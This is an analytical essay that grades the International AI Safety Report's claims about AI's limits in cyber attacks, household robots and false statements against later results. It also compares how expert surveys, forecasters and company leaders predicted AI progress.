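Defenders have less evidence about AI from daily work than from competitions. Britain's government has begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between organisations. A company that can check its code with AI and install fixes within hours may be safer than in 2024, while a hospital with old equipment may be in more danger.

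### Scores and warnings

| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks (interim report, executive summary) | Yes | Almost 15 months, after DARPA's final | Too low |
| Models appear unable to carry out multi-step tasks (interim report) | Yes | Just under 24 months, after AISI's simulations | Too low |
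| No "substantial evidence" of automation that could tip the balance towards attackers (interim report, section 4.1.3) | Yes | Disputed after 30 months | None shown |
| No published system has autonomously broken into a real network (January 2025 edition) | Yes | About 18 months, after the test incidents | Too low |
| One agent found 77% of flaws and placed in the top 5% (2026 edition) | No | Wrong from the start | Too high |
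| Fully autonomous attacks "have not been reported" (2026 edition) | Yes | About 6 months, after the test incidents | Too low |

The interim report did warn, in section 4.1.3, that better planning "could unlock more sophisticated cyber capabilities", including finding and exploiting flaws at scale and carrying out long strategies without human guidance. AI systems later did much of this in DARPA's final and AISI's simulations. The warning identified planning as the missing ability but gave no date.

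The executive summary omits this warning. Its highlights mention AI-enabled hacking only as one of several risks that "could emerge" as AI advances and whose likelihood researchers debated. The warning was therefore easier to miss for hurried readers, who were more likely to mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of ability.

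## Household robots and false statements

All three full-length reports listed doing housework with robots and dependably avoiding false statements among the things AI could not do. By 5 December 2026, these two judgements had stood for 30 months. The interim report's other judgement of this kind, on novel ideas, had lasted almost 28 months, so these two have lasted only about two months longer so far.

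### "Cannot yet themselves control"

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that AI models "cannot yet effectively control physical robots or machines", because it was hard to connect them to the systems that drive a robot's motors. Section 1.2 of the January edition has a stronger claim in bold, that general-purpose AI systems can plan robot movements but "cannot yet themselves control physical robots or machines". That sentence omits "effectively", but at the end of the paragraph Bengio used the word again and limited the claim to "many useful tasks such as household work".

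The bold sentence was wrong when it was published. The same paragraph mentions RT-2-X, a Google model that generates robot movements, and describes such abilities as "relatively rudimentary" rather than absent. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a much stronger counterexample, came out in October 2024, over a month before the edition's evidence cutoff. It described a single model from the company Physical Intelligence that could control several kinds of robot.

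The researchers started with a model trained on text and images from the internet. They added a smaller network for movement and trained the combined model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The model receives two or three camera images, a written command and the robot's current joint angles. It produces the next 50 movements in one batch, starting from random numbers and correcting them in ten small steps until they form a sensible motion. At full speed, the robot carries out a batch in one second.

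π0 was almost perfect at folding a T-shirt laid out flat and at the easier table-clearing tasks, with ten attempts at each task. After extra training on particular chores, robots using it also unloaded a dryer, folded crumpled clothes and packed eggs into a carton, with more mixed results. These tests refute the claim that AI could not control robots. They are weaker evidence about housework, because the robots had practised most of the chores beforehand.

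The bold sentence is still nearly right about the models behind chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but they can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. But the International AI Safety Report's definition of general-purpose AI includes robot-control models, so Bengio's sentence also covered π0. Google followed in March 2025 with a version of Gemini 2.0 that controls robots directly, announced in *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*.

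### Robots in other people's homes

Physical Intelligence tested its next model in three real homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (2025) describes two-armed robots on wheels putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. The robots made ten attempts at each task, and many tasks took two to five minutes. A person gave only a general command, such as to put the dishes in the sink, and the model generated the steps.

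The researchers reported that the robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. However, the scoring gave credit for each completed step, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about 50%. A high average score therefore doesn't mean the robots usually finished the task.

The best evidence that the model had learned something general was that its performance in mock homes improved as the number of places in its training data rose from 3 to 104. With 104 places, it did about as well as a version trained on the test homes themselves. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that the robot's arm hid from its cameras.

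In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that robots could follow commands like "clean the kitchen" in an "unfamiliar, controlled environment". The robots were tested in real homes, so "controlled" understates the result. They were still right to keep listing housework among the things AI systems could not do, because putting dishes in a sink is a small part of washing up. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a later model had folded laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, which is useful housework but only one chore.

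Companies began selling home robots before AI could run them without human help. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. For chores that NEO had not learned, buyers could have a 1X employee operate it remotely. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, a person controlled it for every task. Chores done by remote operation are not evidence of what AI can do, though they may make a robot worth buying.

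Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, the predecessor of its current robot model, show how uneven these abilities are. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates for the humanoid Apollo with two types of hand.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
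| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as "slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks". Housework combines many such tasks. Suppose a robot has to pick something up from the floor, sweep with a dustpan and tie the rubbish bag, with one attempt at each. If the attempts are independent, it completes all three with probability

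0.457 × 0.32 × 0.44 ≈ 0.064,

or about one time in 16. A robot that notices a failure and tries again would do better, but some failures, such as a dropped glass, leave nothing to retry.

### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The best success rate for a robot at work comes from car factories. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. A newer version of the Apollo robot used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers, with a success rate of 96%. Another model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

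The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that this was a proof of concept and that the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 could easily have a true success rate as low as 80%, while one that succeeded 960 times out of 1,000 almost certainly has a true rate above 94%.

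Even if the 96% figure were reliable, it would be weak evidence of how well robots work in homes. A factory can give a robot the same brackets, bins and containers every day, and engineers can train the model for that one job. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had improved performance markedly and that little of the gain was lost on the real line. Spending weeks retraining a robot for each task in each household would be impractical.

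Google DeepMind also tested the new model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task. Even if the dustpan success rate doubled to 64%, the robot would still fail more than a third of the time.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested whether ordinary language models could operate a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. The test is a research preview, and with so few episodes the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. A simulation also leaves out much of what makes housework hard, such as worn hinges and wet plates.

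### Wrong answers from better models

The interim report described false statements as a downside of creativity. A model that can produce new text can also invent citations, biographies and facts, a failure known as *hallucination*. The January edition reported that the best models scored above 92% on undergraduate-level knowledge tests in subjects such as chemistry and law, but still commonly made things up. Both can be true because the tests mostly cover well-documented subjects, while users ask about all kinds of things.

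Models' accuracy depends heavily on how well a subject is covered. One study cited in the 2026 edition found that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

Newer models have not always been more truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave false information in 33% of its answers on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about public figures. The earlier o1 did so in 16% of its answers, and the smaller o4-mini in 48%. o3 also got more answers right than o1, because it attempted more of the questions that o1 had left unanswered.

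*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where false statements come from and why they persist. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model just after its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10% chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than an honest admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of

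p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of nine points, it should be more than 90% sure.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's published results for two small models on SimpleQA show how much the scoring matters.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
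|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, but it made almost three times as many false statements. Companies that compete on accuracy alone therefore have a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

This account implies that developers could greatly reduce false statements by changing what they reward, without any breakthrough. It does not imply that they could eliminate them, because this also depends on a model's confidence being accurate, and a model will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence.

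### Easy questions, asked again

Tests of obscure facts exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter errors. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google instead tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its results don't show how often models make false statements in everyday use.

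Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

A drop of this size doesn't require any special weakness. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each try, it would be right five times in a row with probability

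0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The 97% roughly describes what a person sees when asking a question once, but a company that sends the same kind of question to a model thousands of times a day has to plan for the failures.

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Bengio and colleagues had identified a similar weakness in the 2026 edition, finding that models still struggled to count objects in images and reason about physical space (BetaKit, *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*). A robot that misjudges where a cup is can drop it even if it plans well, so poor vision probably helped keep both items on the list.

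### Scarce data and a strict standard

Robots lag behind chatbots partly because they have far less to learn from. In the interim report, Bengio put the largest sets of training text in 2023 at over 3 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 million hours to read that much. π0's developers trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data, in by far the largest robot-learning experiment they knew of. The text already existed, but somebody had to run physical robots to record their movements.

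Researchers had begun to train robot models on videos of people, and in the January edition Bengio wrote that such methods "will soon open up the data bottleneck". This is one of the few statements about capability in either edition that could have turned out too optimistic.

It has partly come true. π0.5 needed only about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots like those in the test homes, because it also learned from other robots and from the web. Performance fell considerably when the researchers left out the data from other robots, and leaving out the web data made the model worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object. Other sources can therefore replace some of the missing experience, but they have not yet produced a robot that can do the housework. Performance also improved steadily as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, which suggests that experience in real homes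 still matters.

Robots also lack the easy checking that helped AI in mathematics, because a robot may not detect a bad grip until the plate breaks. Statements are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than a robot's actions. A model can look up a date, but no program can check every claim in an open-ended answer, and many claims have no agreed source to check against.

False statements also stayed on the list because of the item's wording. The January edition changed the interim report's "reliably" to "consistently". A system can be reliable and still make occasional errors, but "consistently" sounds stricter, and on its strictest reading a single false statement is enough to keep the item on the list. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote of generating text without false statements "with very high reliability", which allows for rare errors without specifying a rate.

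### Whether anything could overturn it

On the strictest reading, no model that people actually use could ever overturn the statement. If a model makes a false statement in one answer out of 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 answers without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A service that gives a billion answers a day with an error rate of one in a million would still give about 1,000 false answers every day. People and encyclopedias would also fail the same test.

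Taken literally, however, the statement is too easy to disprove. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, and such a program was possible before the interim report was written. Bengio clearly meant a model that also gives useful answers, so any fair test has to set limits on both how often the model may be wrong and how often it may decline to answer.

Once those numbers are fixed, a test is possible, though it may be long. If a model makes no errors in n independent answers, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 answers would therefore take about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and less than once in a million would take about 3 million, all of which someone would have to check.

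A threshold based on how often people make false statements would be more informative. For example, a government deciding whether to let AI answer questions about benefits needs to know whether the AI misleads claimants more often than its staff do. The best models might already meet such a threshold in some fields and fall far short in others. Readers can't learn this from the inability statement, because it will remain true in either case.

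The item on housework is easier to test. Someone could list 20 common chores, choose 50 homes that a robot has never seen, and count how many chores it finishes without remote help or damage. No company appears to have published such a trial. Until one does, the evidence suggests that the item is partly right. Robots have been able to do single chores in unfamiliar homes since 2025, but nobody has shown a robot that a household could leave to clean on its own.

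### Scores for robots and false statements

| Statement | True when published? | Time to overturning | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "cannot yet effectively control" robots (interim report) | Yes | About 5 months, after π0 | Too low |
| AI systems "cannot yet themselves control" robots (January 2025 edition) | No | Wrong from the start | Too low |
| Cannot do useful robotic tasks such as housework (both editions) | Yes | Still true of housework as a whole after 30 months; disputed for single chores after about 11 | Slightly too low, if single chores count |
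| New methods "will soon open up the data bottleneck" (January 2025 edition) | A forecast | Does not apply; partly fulfilled after 22 months | Possibly too high |
| Cannot "reliably" or "consistently" avoid false statements (both editions) | Yes | Still true after 30 months | None |

The forecast about data also gave reason to think the robotics items might become outdated, because it covered both the obstacle and the methods that could remove it. π0.5 used similar methods within three months. On false statements, Bengio wrote in the interim report's executive summary that experts disagreed over whether larger models and better versions of existing techniques would solve "reliability and factual accuracy" or whether AI needed new breakthroughs. He did not suggest that developers might be rewarding the wrong thing.

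## How forecasters and expert surveys did on the same questions

Apart from those on housework and truthfulness, most of the reports' judgements about the limits of AI soon proved too low. That counts against the reports only if other people made more accurate forecasts from the same public evidence. Professional forecasters, AI researchers, users of prediction markets and heads of AI companies had all published dates or probabilities. Ranking all their forecasts together would be unfair, because someone forecasting in 2025 had four more years of evidence than someone forecasting in 2021.

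### 2021: scores on MATH

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose Berkeley research group had built the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on it from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. AI's best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters hadn't expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt.

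The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about 2022. They would still have been wrong by about three years on when AI would pass 50%.

They also underestimated AI's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. But they were somewhat too optimistic about how well AI would recognise images altered to fool it.

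Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, another group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, and both results fell well within his predicted ranges. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had done about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU for the second year in a row.

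### 2022: the tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

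| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score on that question is

(0.023 − 1)² + (0.977 − 0)² ≈ 1.91,

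close to the worst possible score of 2. The domain experts score 1.67, and anyone who had tossed a coin would have scored 0.5.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Stronger evidence is that all four results surprised the superforecasters in the same direction. But the four mistakes were not independent, since anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

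Part of the error came from missing recent news. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. They had apparently not seen that AI had just scored 50%, which the AI experts were more likely to know.

The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

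### 2023 and 2024: what AI researchers expected

Surveys of researchers are the closest match to the reports' phrase "most experts agree". For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

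The answers depended heavily on wording, so their average is a poor guide to timing. The date for a 50% chance of full automation moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task.

Another survey, of more than 1,000 AI researchers, took place in December 2024, when the evidence for the January 2025 edition closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey, almost 28 years before the median date. The January edition avoided this error because it gave no date for such a result.

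### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The best published forecasts came from a less eminent group. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and the social network X. Most worked in AI but had five years' experience or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

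| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
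| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents who expected superhuman AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a smaller group also came very close, with a final estimate of 42.4%.

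The big surprise was revenue, which grew 4.8-fold from a true starting point of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple, and they started from a figure for OpenAI that was already months old. According to Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same two errors as other respondents. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

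The group also underestimated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the reports cover. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for these risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training.

### 2025 and 2026: the LEAP panel

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel known as LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, and the Institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Most of the experts' early forecasts were far less dramatic than the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

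Several forecasts proved too low within weeks. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The score was based on one quarter's problems, apparently only 15, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Such a small sample makes the exact score unreliable, but five is still a large increase from the one problem that each previous leader had solved.

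In April and May 2026, the experts forecast the longest task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was open. The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, but by the autumn of 2026 extrapolations of METR's chart already gave six to nine hours.

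AI also caught up quickly in forecasting itself. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found AI and superforecasters about level. The forecasts could still prove right, because AI had matched superforecasters but not beaten them.

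LEAP also asked about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for 2030, which resemble the range of outcomes the reports left open. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The Institute first presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress. After criticism, it corrected the description in the white paper and in *Introducing LEAP*. Because the figure is a forecast of opinion, it cannot be converted into a probability for a Brier score.

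### Who expected a Millennium Prize Problem to fall

Several groups made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems before September 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has the largest expert sample. Metaculus users answered three differently worded questions: one by clearthis and Caracoa with a deadline of July 2025, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), and one from October 2024 about an AI working without human help.

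| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 73 Metaculus users | Will AI solve one before July 2025? | 1% |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | When will AI solve an open problem of this kind? | About 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | 277 LEAP experts | Will AI solve one, or substantially assist? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | 230 Metaculus users | Will AI solve the next one? | 38% |
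| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | When will AI solve one independently, with journal publication? | December 2035 |

The 1% forecast was reasonable, since AI solved nothing of the kind by July 2025. The later forecasts look worse, partly because of their wording. Many LEAP experts pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made a "yes" almost impossible by 2027 or even 2030. Their low numbers partly reflect that delay. The 2035 date also reflects the time a journal needs and a requirement that no human help the AI.

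The experts also disagreed about the mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance of success by 2030 at 50% or more, citing olympiad gold and how easily a computer can check a proof. Sceptics answered that olympiad problems take an afternoon and need only known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious on them, a view that lasted until September 2026.

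Todd, who had argued publicly for fast progress, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd writes that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the wave of AI solutions. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Prediction markets did better on FrontierMath. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money market, gave 2026 a 41% chance of being the year AI first scored 80%, the highest chance for any year (*By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*). Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026. The LEAP forecasts Todd took part in were much lower, and Todd had not expected such a score until about 2030.

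### Predictions that came late or failed

The heads of AI companies mostly erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their predictions for 2025 as misses:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

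Some of these predictions missed by more than others. Amodei's was wrong for programmers in general, but roughly a year early for Anthropic, an unusual company where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by 2026. Musk's was wrong by a wide margin, since the best models of 2025 still failed many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that ordinary people had solved. The site also picks the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

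Google DeepMind's chief executive came very close on the timing of one forecast. In January 2025, he said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". The proof appeared about two months after that period ended, but it came from OpenAI. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

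Researchers outside the companies also sometimes expected progress too early. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Its creators graded it in early 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR's trial showing a slowdown had not yet come out. One of them explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the scenario's worst mark was due more to the correction of that starting estimate than to slow growth.

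Revenue was higher than even this scenario projected. *AI 2027* projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

The essay series *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the series' major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade away.

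Revenue has grown fast, but Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what most forecasters had expected. HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Altman's forecast of agents in the workforce was too early, but use of AI at work has grown faster than most forecasters thought it would. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

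### Who changed their minds in 2026

Many prominent forecasters at first pushed their dates for advanced AI later, which was the wrong direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows the creators of *AI 2027* moving their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Metaculus users' median date for artificial general intelligence also moved two years later, to 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That question requires general robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if other AI capabilities advanced quickly.

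New measurements reversed the movement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their dates changed little in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

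In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, the probability of this speed-up had been under 4%. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The five-month figure is rough, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

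The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of view on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

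The researcher Ege Erdil still forecasts later dates. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The new proofs do not refute his forecast, because answers in most other fields are much harder to check.

LEAP asked experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average started lower and rose about twice as much. Both groups answered before the autumn's proofs.

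### The direction of the errors

In mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, expert surveys and crowd forecasts mostly erred in the same direction as the reports, and forecasts for several years ahead were often further off. There was no correct expert consensus that the reports failed to reflect. The December 2024 survey suggests that the reports, if anything, allowed for faster progress in mathematics than the median researcher did.

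A minority of forecasters did better. AI Digest's respondents came close on most benchmarks a year ahead, Manifold traders picked the right year for FrontierMath, and *AI 2027* predicted rapid automation of AI research when few others did. The first two successes were fairly short-range forecasts of benchmarks that already had scores. Most of these forecasters still underestimated revenue, and nobody in these groups is on record as having correctly predicted when the Navier–Stokes proof would come.

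The overestimates were on other questions. For example, company leaders expected general intelligence and workplace agents too soon, and forecasters expected too much resistance to doctored images and too much public worry about technology. The common forecast that employment and GDP would change little by 2026 was about right. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same divide in Kokotajlo's 2021 account of AI's future, where the technical predictions mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasters could extend a steady curve of test scores, but they had no comparable curve for how voters or governments would react.

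## Why a consensus report might lag, and whether this one did

A report can lag in two ways. It can miss evidence that is already public, or it can report the evidence correctly and still fall behind the technology soon afterwards. The International AI Safety Report rarely lagged in the first way but often did in the second. There are five plausible causes, and each would produce a different pattern of errors.

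| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Delay between closing the text and publishing it | Statements fail between the two dates, and editions with newer evidence hold up better |
| Rules that favour established sources | The writers leave out strong results that companies kept back or announced informally |
| Drafting by agreement | The text is milder than the views of individual contributors |
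| Present-tense wording | Statements are true when published and fail later, with no warning in the sentence itself |
| A subject that surprised everyone | Outsiders who follow none of the report's rules make the same errors |

### Testing the five causes

Publishing the January 2025 edition as soon as it closed would have done only a little to keep it current. It came out 55 days after it closed, and the next full edition came out 425 days after that same closing date. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 4.3 months, it grows by about a third in 55 days and more than ninefold in 425.

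Newer evidence did not help much either. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 contradicted statements about new ideas or long projects in the May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026 editions, so the seven-month-old edition did no better than the 28-month-old one. The delay between the closing date and publication clearly mattered once, when OpenAI announced o3 in that interval, and the Chair's note addressed the announcement.

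The report's rules on sources were fairly loose and allowed preprints and company announcements. Some of what it missed, such as the π0 robot model and falling list prices, was public and allowed under those rules. One case better fits the idea that source rules caused the lag. The Key Update of October 2025 said that the best models solved "over 60%" of SWE-bench Verified, using data from the research group Epoch AI. After GPT-5's release that August, a forum commenter had put the best score at about 75%. Different test software could explain the gap, so this is weak evidence.

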